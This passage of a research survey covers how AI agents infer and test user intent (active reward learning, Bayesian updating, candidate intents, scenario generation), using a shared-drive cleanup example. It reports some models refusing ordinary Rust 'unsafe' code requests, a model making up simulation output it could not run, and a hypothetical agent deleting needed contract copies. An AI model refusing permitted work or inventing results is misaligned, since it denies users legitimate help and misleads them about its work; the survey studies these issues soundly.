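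The middle rows of the table are realistic. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that people disagreed on 23 to 37 per cent of judgements in three projects that trained language models on human feedback. If all the disagreement came from independent errors in choosing between two options, each person was wrong about 13 to 25 per cent of the time. Some of it presumably reflected different values, which more answers would not resolve.

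Freedman and colleagues study a learner that can consult several people of differing reliability. Their bounds on the number of questions depend on the accuracy of the least reliable person on the closest comparison, so near-ties take many questions to settle. Errors can also be useful, because how often someone picks the worse of two items indicates how much worse it is. A less reliable person is therefore sometimes more informative than a nearly perfect one.

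Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, consider a teacher who labels actions as good or bad and is right with probability above ½ + Δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their learner needs at most about H·D²/Δ² labels, where H is the number of steps in the task and D measures the complexity of the set of functions that might describe the teacher's answers. If those functions are weighted sums of features, D grows in proportion to the number of features.

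The learner asks about the action on which the functions that still fit the answers so far disagree most. The total disagreement over K questions grows only as √K, so the disagreement per question has to fall. Once it is below Δ for every action, the learner can label them all correctly. Making the agent's policy more precise then requires no more labels, because each action is either good or bad. But if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent, Δ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the limit on the number of questions rises ninefold.

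In a small simulation, Kong and Yang's learner needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while a learner that did not choose its questions needed about 200. Their proof again assumes that the set of functions includes the true one.

### Acting well without identifying the intent

An agent may be able to satisfy a user without knowing the user's exact intent. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that answers a question and then sees a correct answer, but never finds out whether its own was acceptable. If the true reward function is in a known list of N candidates and the demonstrations are always correct, their algorithm makes at most log2(N) mistakes. For the 30-token descriptions, the limit is about 500 mistakes, regardless of the number of tasks.

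Each of the N candidates starts with a weight of 1. An answer's support is the total weight of the candidates that would accept it, and the algorithm gives the answer with the most support. When it sees the demonstration, it removes the candidates that would reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of those that would accept the demonstrated answer but reject the algorithm's. The algorithm's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the removals take away at least as much weight as the doubling adds, and the total never rises above N. The true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes 2^M is at most N.

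The doubling matters because demonstrations can't rule out a permissive candidate. Suppose a user keeps every file that has no copy. The user may forbid deleting such files or may not mind either way, and both candidates fit however many demonstrations the user gives. If the learner deletes such a file and then sees the user keep it, the algorithm gives more weight to the stricter candidate. A plain majority vote among the candidates that fit can make a number of mistakes proportional to N itself.

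*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves that the number of demonstrations must in general grow with log N, because the N candidates may differ on about log2(N) separate kinds of question, and the learner needs information about many of them.

The guarantee is hard to use, though, because the algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate, and no computer could store one for each possible 30-token description. A neural network can represent far more reward functions compactly, but Joshi and colleagues count up to 32 bits for each of its parameters. At 32 bits each, a billion parameters would put the limit at 32 billion mistakes.

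### When a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that deletes the only copy of a contract can't undo the loss by learning from the mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask how often an agent must consult a mentor to avoid catastrophe. In their model, each action has some probability of being safe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of completing the whole series of tasks without a catastrophe. The agent never sees the probabilities. When it asks for help, it learns only what the mentor would do.

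In the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of tasks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. There are more sections than the agent asks questions, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but there are enough tasks that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

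Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can do better under two conditions. First, advice carries over between similar situations, so that using the mentor's advice from one situation in another adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between them. Second, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity also requires that the situations not be concentrated on a few special cases. The agent then mostly follows the policies that have best matched the mentor's answers, and asks when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. As the number of tasks grows, the share of tasks on which it asks falls towards zero, and so does the risk of catastrophe it adds beyond the mentor's own.

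The share of tasks on which the agent asks a question can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the guaranteed upper limit on the number of questions grows with the number of tasks T as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 1, the limit on the share halves when the number of tasks grows 64-fold. With n = 10, halving it takes about a four-trillion-fold increase. An agent might need far fewer questions in practice.

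The first condition is also hard to meet for a shared drive. Two reports may have the same age, size and folder, yet the law may require the company to keep only one of them. If the description of the situation omits that difference, the mentor's permission to delete the report that isn't required will lead the agent to delete the required one too.

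## How to get candidate intents when they cannot be listed

The counts of questions and answers above assume that the candidates include the true intent. Because of the enumeration problem, nobody can guarantee this for a request such as "clean up the shared drive", and a list of every possible description would be too long to use. A practical method has to work with a short list, so someone has to decide which intents to include.

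A user's wishes may also change while the agent works. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a shopping agent for cake ingredients, then settles on a vanilla cake for 12, rules out dairy when the agent asks a question, and later names particular brands. A list of candidate intents written before the conversation might miss the final request because the user had not yet thought of it. Methods from 2023 and 2024 often asked people structured questions, such as which of two options they preferred. Ma and colleagues let the user talk freely while a language model writes, revises and discards candidate intents.

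### A list that changes during the conversation

Ma and colleagues start from the *assistance game*, a model in which a person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows. The agent therefore has a reason to ask questions and learn from what the person does. In the usual version, the person has one fixed goal from a known set. Ma and colleagues let the person have a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and call this an *open-universe assistance game*. The reward is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied.

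Exact inference isn't feasible when a goal can be any piece of text, so the proposed method, GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue), approximates it. It begins with a single placeholder that stands for "something else". After each round, a language model reads the conversation and the existing candidates and writes a few new ones. Each candidate lists up to eight goals, which can include things the user hasn't mentioned but probably wants. For the shared drive, a candidate might be "delete old drafts, keep anything signed, leave the finance folder alone".

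The model also removes candidates that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive, but always keeps the placeholder. To rank the rest, the program samples 30 per cent of the possible pairs and asks a model which candidate in each pair better represents what the user wants. If the model picks one, the winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. If it judges them equally likely, each gets a win point, and if it judges them equally unlikely, each gets a loss point.

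The program then estimates how often each candidate would win in the long run. If a candidate has w win points and l loss points, a Beta distribution with α = w + 1 and β = l + 1 describes its win rate:

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

The agent acts on a candidate if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Three clear wins and no losses give a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012, which is enough. Two clear wins are not enough, and a candidate with one clear loss needs about eight.

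In the last step, a model chooses whether to work towards the candidates that passed both thresholds or ask the user about those that did not. A simpler version of GOOD skips the comparisons and asks the model for the most likely candidate.

The win rates are not a posterior. They don't add up to one, so several candidates can pass at once, which makes sense if the goals are compatible. More seriously, the variance tends to fall as comparisons accumulate, even though each comparison uses the same model and the same conversation. The agent could therefore become more certain by making more comparisons, without learning anything new from the user.

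Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two sets of coding tasks. In each case, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than agents that planned from the full conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. The evidence is modest because they tried seven combinations of models and settings for GOOD, and judging it by the best of the seven favors it. Language models also played the users and scored the results, though in a small check, human raters ranked the methods much as the scoring model did.

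### Recognising an intent and proposing one

A separate experiment tested only the ranking step, using 30 multiple-choice science questions in place of user goals. In one version, the candidates were four rephrasings of each of the five answer options, so the right answer was always among the 20. In the other, a model read the question without the options and wrote ten candidate answers.

| Method | Right answer listed | Model writes the candidates |
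|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking | 100% | 33% |
| Asking for the most likely candidate | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Asking for a probability for each candidate | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answering directly from the question | – | 37% |
| Answering from a summary of the question | – | 33% |

Pairwise ranking was clearly the best method when the right answer was on the list. When a model had to write the list, ranking was no better than answering the question directly, which was right 11 times out of 30. This is probably because the model's list often lacked the right answer, so no ranking method could have chosen it.

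With only 30 questions, the small differences in the right-hand column could easily be chance, but the fall from 30 right answers to about ten is too large for that. Some of the fall may come from ranking. The scores do not distinguish lists that lacked the right answer from lists where the model overlooked it, and ten answers by the same model may be harder to tell apart than five exam options.

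The test is also weak evidence of how often a model would miss a real user's intent. A model answering a science question gets no further clues, whereas an agent can look at the files on the drive and ask the user questions. But a user's reason may be personal or specific to one company, which would make it harder to guess than a fact in a textbook.

### Whether language models update correctly

Proposing candidate intents is the main obstacle only if models can weigh evidence about them over several answers. Results on whether they can are mixed. *BASIL* (2025) reports that Qiu and colleagues found that language models' updates depart further from Bayes' rule than people's do. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models shown a series of biased coin flips broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that the models' errors came mainly from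 poor starting beliefs.

Qiu and colleagues' task resembles the problem of learning what a user wants. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then sees which one the user prefers. The user's preferences are described by four weights, one each for departure time, duration, stops and price. Each weight has one of five values, so there are at most 5⁴ = 625 possible preferences.

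*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on this task. The version without special training agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. The version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69 per cent of the time, and the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed 84 per cent of the time.

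A model learns more from an ideal assistant's guesses than from the user's true choices. The user's next choice may depend on a preference that earlier choices haven't revealed, so it can look arbitrary, whereas the ideal assistant's guess always reflects the evidence so far. When the model trained on those guesses disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. For the model trained on true choices, the figures were 48 and 26 per cent.

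Newer models can do much better without such training if they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models invented problems in which they had to identify a protein from experimental results. The prompt listed all eight possible classes and the probabilities needed for an exact answer. Without reasoning, the models ended up giving the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. With reasoning, the best of them matched the program.

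In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as necessary. When it could not run one, it made up the output or used crude approximations. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian program.

Models' probabilities are less consistent across conversations than within one. Filbry and colleagues also asked models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring above various thresholds on a review site. In separate conversations, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability in more than half the cases. Within a single conversation, this happened in 10 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for the smaller Gemma 4. An agent that works with someone over several sessions should therefore store its probabilities instead of recalculating them each time.

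Bayesian updating can also help when the probabilities are only rough. *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant that compares, for each item in a scene, how likely the customer's words would be if they liked the item and if they disliked it. The assistant's first recommendation was right 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.9 per cent without this step. As in the flight and protein tasks, the true answer was among the listed candidates.

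### What happens when the true intent is missing

Suppose the user wants the shared drive to look tidy before an audit, but the agent considers only the four intents from earlier. It gives each a 25 per cent probability and assumes one answer in ten is a mistake. It asks twice whether to delete a large, outdated report that has no copy. The user says no both times because the auditors may want it. The agent then asks twice whether to delete a spare copy of a large, current file, and the user says yes both times because the copy looks like clutter.

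"Remove only duplicates" predicts all four answers, so its probability rises to 97.6 per cent. The agent then deletes the copies of signed contracts that the user had put in a folder for the auditors.

The audit also predicts all four answers, so if it had been on the list with the same starting probability as the others, it and "remove only duplicates" would each have reached about 49 per cent. The agent would then have had a reason to look for a scenario that distinguishes them, such as a question about the contract copies.

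Even if the agent happens to ask that question, it may not discover its mistake. One refusal lowers the probability of "remove only duplicates" only from 97.6 to 88.9 per cent, because the agent can treat the refusal as a slip. After three refusals, "reorganise without deleting" rises to 88.9 per cent, although the user has already agreed to delete two files. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so the agent moves from one wrong intent to another.

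### Ways to notice a missing intent

An agent can reserve some probability for an intent it hasn't thought of, as GOOD does with its placeholder. To use this in Bayes' rule, the agent has to decide how likely each answer would be if none of the listed intents were true. The simplest choice is 50 per cent for yes and 50 per cent for no. The table shows the probabilities in the audit example with and without the placeholder. All the candidates start equally likely, and the last three answers are the refusals to delete a contract copy.

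| Candidate | 4 answers, no placeholder | 7 answers, no placeholder | 4 answers, with placeholder | 7 answers, with placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free storage | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Delete outdated files | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Remove only duplicates | 97.6% | 9.9% | 89.3% | 4.5% |
| Reorganise without deleting | 1.2% | 88.9% | 1.1% | 40.9% |
| None of these | – | – | 8.5% | 54.0% |

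The placeholder becomes the most likely candidate after the three refusals, so the agent would know to stop and reconsider. It helps little after the first four answers, because nothing in them suggests an intent is missing. So it protects the user only if, before deleting anything, the agent asks about something the listed intents get wrong. Ma and colleagues compare whole systems, so their results don't show how much the placeholder contributes to GOOD.

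When the answers are surprising, the agent can ask a language model for new candidates. Filbry and colleagues tested something similar with the game of Twenty Questions, in which the target could be any animal. The model kept a list of possible animals, adding some and removing others each round. Without reasoning, some weaker models ended up giving the right animal almost no probability. Reasoning brought the newer models much closer to a Bayesian baseline that used their own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. This suggests that a changing list can work, although animals are much easier to think of than a user's reasons for cleaning a drive.

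A model that writes new candidates after seeing all the answers can fit those answers perfectly by adding an exception for every surprise, as in "remove duplicates, except the three that the user wanted to keep". Such an intent doesn't predict the next answer. *BASIL* describes an earlier method by Ellis in which a language model writes candidates and the program then weights them by their fit to the evidence and their prior probability, which should be very low for a contrived intent.

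A plausible intent can still gain probability quickly when it is added late. If the agent adds the audit after seven answers, with only a hundredth of the prior weight of each original intent, the audit's probability would already be about 42 per cent because it predicts all seven answers. In Filbry and colleagues' game, every animal on the current list has the same prior. This is reasonable for animals, but doing the same for intents would give contrived ones as much prior weight as plausible ones.

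An agent can also test its list by checking whether the best candidate gets more answers wrong than people's error rate would explain. The seven answers in the example are too few for this test. "Reorganise without deleting" gets two of them wrong, but if one answer in ten is a mistake, two or more errors would occur about 15 per cent of the time even if that intent were true. Asking a second language model for candidates takes less effort, but it helps only if that model doesn't miss the same intents.

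### Intents that users can read and edit

If the candidate intents are written in plain language, the user can point out what is missing or wrong. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a form of this with people. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. After each choice, the program tells the person what it has inferred, for example that they like emotionally rich films. The person can then confirm or remove the statement or, in another version, change its strength.

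Wojtowicz and colleagues ran experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. Learning preferences in terms of the named dimensions made predictions of participants' other choices more accurate, and participants' edits to the inferred preferences improved the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. These results are more convincing than those from simulated users because participants corrected inferences about their own preferences.

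However, people could only edit statements about dimensions the model had already found. In the shared-drive example, there might be no statement about auditors to correct. An agent would also need to let the user add new statements, and the user would have to realise that the agent needed the information.

The dimensions captured only about 14 to 17 per cent of the variation among the options for dilemmas, films and wines, and only 6 per cent for responses from language models. The best possible set of the same size would have captured about twice as much in the first three domains and seven times as much for the responses. These figures measure coverage only roughly, because the variation includes differences between options that nobody cares about, so a low figure doesn't prove that the list lacks something people want.

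A readable description may also be false. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe what a reward model prefers. Developers train reward models to score responses in a way that imitates human preferences. To check a description, they added the behaviour it mentioned to a low-scoring response and removed it from a high-scoring one. If the description was right, the first score should rise and the second should fall. Even after training, only 38 to 48 per cent of the descriptions passed both tests.

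An agent could check candidate intents in the same way. If it thinks the user wants duplicates removed, it could show them two versions of a drive that differ only in whether a file has a copy. But a user will judge only a few altered drives, far fewer than the thousands of altered responses a reward model can score.

Users' remarks can be useful evidence even when users don't edit a list. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a driver's corrections to a semi-autonomous car with remarks such as "Stay far from the cones!" A swerve might mean that the driver wants to avoid the cones or to change lanes, and the remark indicates which. A language model turns the remark into an estimate of how the reward should change and how much confidence to place in that change. In simulations, the method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70 per cent compared with using the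 corrections alone. It still relies on a fixed list of features, so it could not learn that cones matter if nobody had put them on the list.

### Predicting the goal without listing candidates

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing whole goals by predicting each part of the goal separately. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the player can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the player builds.

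Laidlaw and colleagues report more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. That figure is plausible because a house can occupy up to 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 positions, and ten block types, including air, allow 10^576 arrangements. Identifying one of 10^400 equally likely goals would take about 1,300 yes/no answers.

For each of the 1,100 positions in the game's grid, the assistant's neural network predicts how likely each of the ten block types is. These 11,000 probabilities are enough to evaluate an action, without a probability for each house, because each block earns its reward separately. A correct block is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, so if a position has an 80 per cent chance of being stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

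The same network also predicts what the player will do next, so the assistant can simulate several moves ahead before choosing one. The assistant learned by playing with a simulated player, which Laidlaw and colleagues based on 18 recorded games by five people. In tests with this simulated player, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house, and the player needed 179 building actions instead of 245. An assistant that imitated an expert helper built about 3 per cent.

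Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The new assistant also learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

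This shows that an assistant can be useful to real people without a list of their possible goals, at least in a game with a clear way to describe any finished house. The assistant still depended on examples, because its practice goals came from a collection of houses that people had built. The test houses were new to it but came from the same collection. During training, the program also had the true plan of every house, so it could check the assistant's predictions.

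For the shared drive, a similar assistant could predict whether the user would keep, delete or move each file. After a few corrections, it might learn to leave the contract copies alone without ever evaluating an audit as a possible explanation. But developers would need many example drives, each paired with the final state its user wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large collection of task descriptions and having a language model play the user. Developers would then still face a form of the enumeration problem, because they would have to choose which tasks and users to include.

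Files also depend on one another more than blocks do in this game. If a user wants to keep exactly one of two identical reports and doesn't mind which, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the one to delete. Each would also have a 50 per cent chance if the user were equally likely to want both reports kept or both deleted. To avoid deleting the last copy, the assistant would have to predict what the user wants for the two files together.

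## How to write scenarios in which candidate intents lead to different actions

An agent that has a short list of candidate intents still needs a situation that tells them apart. With four intents and one folder, a person can find one by eye. With dozens of intents and thousands of files, a language model would have to write the situations and a program would have to choose among them. The procedure goes like this:

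1. The program takes the current candidates, such as the plain-language goals that Ma and colleagues keep on their changing list.
2. A language model reads two or more of them and writes situations in which they conflict.
3. For each situation, a model predicts what a user with each intent would want done.
4. The program discards implausible situations and scores the rest by how well the predicted actions separate the candidates.
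5. The user responds to the situation with the highest score, and the program updates the probabilities and starts again.

After each answer, a language model could write a new batch of scenarios to distinguish between the candidate intents that remain likely, rather than writing every scenario in advance. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly let their program evaluate a fresh set of environments in each round.

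*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) tested this procedure with questions instead of whole environments. In a game of Twenty Questions about animals, a model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and proposed five yes/no questions. It then predicted the answer to each question for each animal, and the program asked whichever question came closest to splitting the list in half. The model found the right animal in fewer rounds than when it wrote a single question, or wrote five and picked the one it judged best.

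The result depended on the list being varied and accurate. When Kobalczyk and colleagues asked the model for "diverse" and "representative" animals, their measure of variety rose from 0.46 to 0.57 for lists of ten, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for lists of 30. As answers accumulated, the model listed more animals that contradicted them, so the program had it check every animal and replace any that didn't fit the answers. Treating the listed animals as equally likely worked better than using the model's probabilities, which often favoured the wrong animals. An agent that relied on such probabilities could waste questions on the intents most familiar to the model.

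In a second experiment, the candidates were computer programs written from an ambiguous request, and the questions were test inputs. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts names. One program may put capital letters first while another ignores case, and the input "adam, Zoe" separates the two. Kobalczyk and colleagues ran every candidate on every proposed input, so they didn't have to rely on a model's predictions. Models wrote correct programs more often after four inputs chosen using these outputs than after four proposed without selection. The advantage was smaller for more capable models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may gain less. The answers also came from the correct program instead of a user, so they contained no mistakes.

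### How many bits a folder is worth

Suppose the four intents for the shared drive are equally likely, so identifying the right one takes 2 bits. If each intent calls for exactly one action on a folder, the information that folder provides is the entropy of those actions, which depends on how many intents lead to each action.

| What the folder holds | Free storage | Delete outdated files | Remove only duplicates | Reorganise without deleting | Bits | Bits if one answer in ten is wrong |
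|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's two-page price list, with no copy | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Bulky old reports, each with an exact copy in the archive | Delete | Delete | Delete | Keep | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| One large, outdated report with no copy | Delete | Delete | Keep | Keep | 1 | 0.53 |
| A bulky video of last month's office party, a one-page memo from 2009 and a spare copy of the price list, of which the user may delete at most one | Delete the video | Delete the memo | Delete the copy | Delete nothing | 2 | 1.37 |

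Asking about the price list would reveal nothing, because every user would keep it. Asking about the bulky old reports gives 0.81 bits on average. A quarter of the time, the user keeps them, which rules out three intents and gives 2 bits. Otherwise the user deletes them, which rules out one intent and gives about 0.42 bits. Asking about the single report with no copy rules out two intents whatever the answer.

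Kobalczyk and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of answers, it is best to split equally likely candidates evenly among them. The last folder allows four answers and so provides 2 bits, but the user has to look at three files. Two well-chosen questions about single files would provide as much information and might take less effort.

A search for the highest score can also favour contrived folders. A model might generate a drive where every file is either enormous or empty, because that makes the intents easy to separate. But the user's answer about that drive might not apply to their real files. It's probably safer to start from a folder the user already has and change one thing about it.

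Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, write scenarios in a similar way, though for a different purpose. They train a model to follow a *model specification*, a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. The model first writes short contrasts between good and bad behaviour and develops each into a broad situation. In a separate step, the same model rejects unsuitable or repetitive situations. It then turns each remaining situation into pairs of tasks that differ in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether anyone has authorised the agent to act. The model produced 7,137 pairs from 935 situations.

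For the shared drive, a matched pair could be the same large, outdated report with and without a copy in the archive. A user who wants to free storage or remove outdated files would delete it in both cases. A user who wants only duplicates removed would delete it only if it had a copy, and a user who wants nothing deleted would keep it in both. The pair provides 1.5 bits, less than the 2 bits available from the two best questions, but if the user treats the two reports differently, it shows that the copy is the reason. The pair can also reveal a missing intent. None of the four candidates would keep the report when it has a copy and delete it when it doesn't, so a user who repeatedly did that would have a reason that wasn't on the list.

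### Separating unclear wishes from missing facts

The simple entropy of the actions is misleading when a model can't say for certain what a user with a given intent would do. Let p_k be the probabilities of the possible actions under intent k, and let p̄ be their average over K equally likely intents. The information that the user's response provides is

H(p̄) − (1/K) × sum over k of H(p_k).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the action, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the intent were known. For the report with no copy, the average is an even split between keeping and deleting, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If one answer in ten is wrong, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain even when the intent is known. Subtracting that from 1 bit gives the 0.53 in the table.

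Now suppose the agent hasn't opened the folder. It might give deletion a 50 per cent chance under every intent because it doesn't know what the files are. The total uncertainty and the uncertainty within each intent are both 1 bit, so the difference is zero. The agent should open the folder before it asks the user anything.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to decide what an agent should do at each step of a task. A model proposes five interpretations of the user's goal and predicts the next action under each. The agent asks the user if the interpretations lead to different actions, and looks for facts with its tools if they agree but the action remains uncertain. The distinction matters because 89.1 per cent of the 19,022 missing-information events in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, concerned facts such as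 bookings and company policy, and only 10.9 per cent concerned the user's wishes.

With this method, which also included a model trained to write the questions, the agent completed 28.2 per cent of retail and airline tasks, compared with 17.4 per cent without it and 23.6 per cent with the best earlier method. The gain suggests that even a model with only 8 billion parameters can predict actions under different goals well enough for the score to be useful. But the method only scores situations that arise during a task and doesn't generate new ones, so it can't be used to find a disagreement before the agent reaches it.

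A program that scores scenarios should also ask a model for the exact action under each intent, such as which files the user would delete, and compare those actions itself, because spelling out what an answer must contain can make a model's judgments more accurate. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models small problems, such as choosing an apartment for a group, in which an exact solver could work out whether an unknown preference affected the decision. The problems came in matched pairs, one where the agent could act at once and one where it couldn't. When the instructions spelled out what an answer had to contain, the share of pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra judged both problems correctly rose from 76.7 to 98.3 per cent.

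### When regret picks a different folder

Information gain measures how much an answer would reveal about the intent, but not how much the agent would lose by getting the intent wrong. The regret method that Kleine Buening and colleagues use for mazes accounts for that loss, so using it can lead to a different choice of scenario than using information gain.

Suppose an agent must decide whether to delete each of two items on the drive and can ask the user about only one. The first is the large, outdated report with no copy, which would stay in the recycle bin for a month if deleted. Whether the agent wrongly deletes or wrongly keeps it, the user needs six minutes to fix the mistake. The second is a folder of several thousand old reports, each with a copy in the archive. The user needs eight hours to restore the files and repair links to them if the agent wrongly deletes the folder, and four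 hours to clear it by hand if the agent wrongly keeps it.

| | Ask about the single report | Ask about the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the answer | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Regret for that item before asking | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| Expected loss across both items after asking | 1 hour | 1.5 minutes |

Before asking, the agent's best choice is to delete the folder, which has a 25 per cent chance of wasting eight hours, so the regret is two hours. A question about the single report provides more information, but half the time it leaves the agent unsure whether the user wants only duplicates removed or nothing deleted. Those two intents call for different actions on the folder, so an expected loss of an hour remains. A question about the folder settles the decision that could waste eight hours and leaves only a small risk of mishandling one report.

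Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, found a similar problem in a driving simulation. They drew 3,000 random settings of how much a passenger might care about different features of a route. The errors in the settings were evenly spread, but the errors in the resulting routes took only a few values, because many settings led to much the same route. Wilde and colleagues therefore showed a simulated user two routes, each the best under a different plausible setting. They chose the pair for which mistaking one setting for the other would worsen the user's route the most. Their method learned good routes faster than one that chose questions to reveal the most about the settings. The questions were also easier to answer, because the two routes differed in ways the user cared about.

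Information gain is sometimes a better guide than regret. Villin and colleagues got better results in mazes with a form of it that counts only uncertainty affecting behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that regret can take less computation because the program doesn't have to consider every possible answer. For a shared drive, however, someone has to estimate how many hours each mistake would waste under each intent, and a model's guesses could easily be wrong.

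Regret also accounts for compromises. Suppose all four users would accept moving the outdated report to cheap archive storage, although two would rather delete it and two would rather leave it where it is. Their first choices split evenly and provide 1 bit of information, but the regret is close to zero because the agent can move the file without knowing the intent. Li, Lin and colleagues likewise expect an agent to act if some action is acceptable under every possible preference, and to ask only if none is. Under the original instructions, 303 of GPT-6-Astra's 321 errors occurred where the model could have acted. A model that looks for conflicts between intents may similarly report some conflicts where a compromise exists.

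### Four hundred thousand conflicts between values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, show that models can write very large numbers of scenarios in which two reasonable principles call for different answers to a request. They used these scenarios to look for gaps and contradictions in model specifications.

One study began with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that earlier research had identified in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and drew 150,000 random pairs from them. Three models, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, each wrote about a third of the scenarios. They were prompted to write a user's question that would force an assistant to trade off the two values in a pair.

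The first drafts were often too mild to force a choice, so the models rewrote each one twice, once leaning heavily towards each value. In one rewritten scenario, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. The assistant has to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice. After removing refusals and incomplete drafts, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had more than 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 were clearly distinct.

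Twelve models then answered the scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To compare the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scoring guide for each value in each scenario, and it matched each answer to the closest description in the guide. Each guide described seven possible responses, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). This was more reliable than asking for a number directly.

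Zhang, Sleight and colleagues measure disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and taking the larger result. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5. A standard deviation that large requires at least two scores to differ by 3 points or more, for example because one model favours a value and another opposes it. Most of the models diverged widely in more than 70,000 scenarios.

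Disagreement also helped to find problems in OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each answer by the five OpenAI models complied with it. A majority of the judges faulted all five answers in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. In some of these scenarios, the specification's requirements conflicted. For instance, models must assume that users have good intentions but also withhold dangerous information, so if a request might be legitimate research, refusing can violate the first rule and helping can violate the second.

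The percentages depend on how strict the judges are. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, all five answers fail in 49.4 per cent of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7 per cent. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the model's curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another objected to the omissions. Such disagreement reveals ambiguous wording in the specification, but it also makes the judges' verdicts a weak standard for individual answers.

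### Why disagreement between models is not enough

Choosing scenarios this way resembles *query by committee*, an older method in which several models that fit the existing data make predictions about new examples, and a person labels the examples the models disagree on most. The twelve models form a committee, but they represent different companies' training rather than different things one user might want.

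Models can disagree when users wouldn't. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, some larger models refused and smaller ones complied. The larger models had apparently reacted to the word "unsafe", so the scenario exposed a mistake rather than separating two plausible intents.

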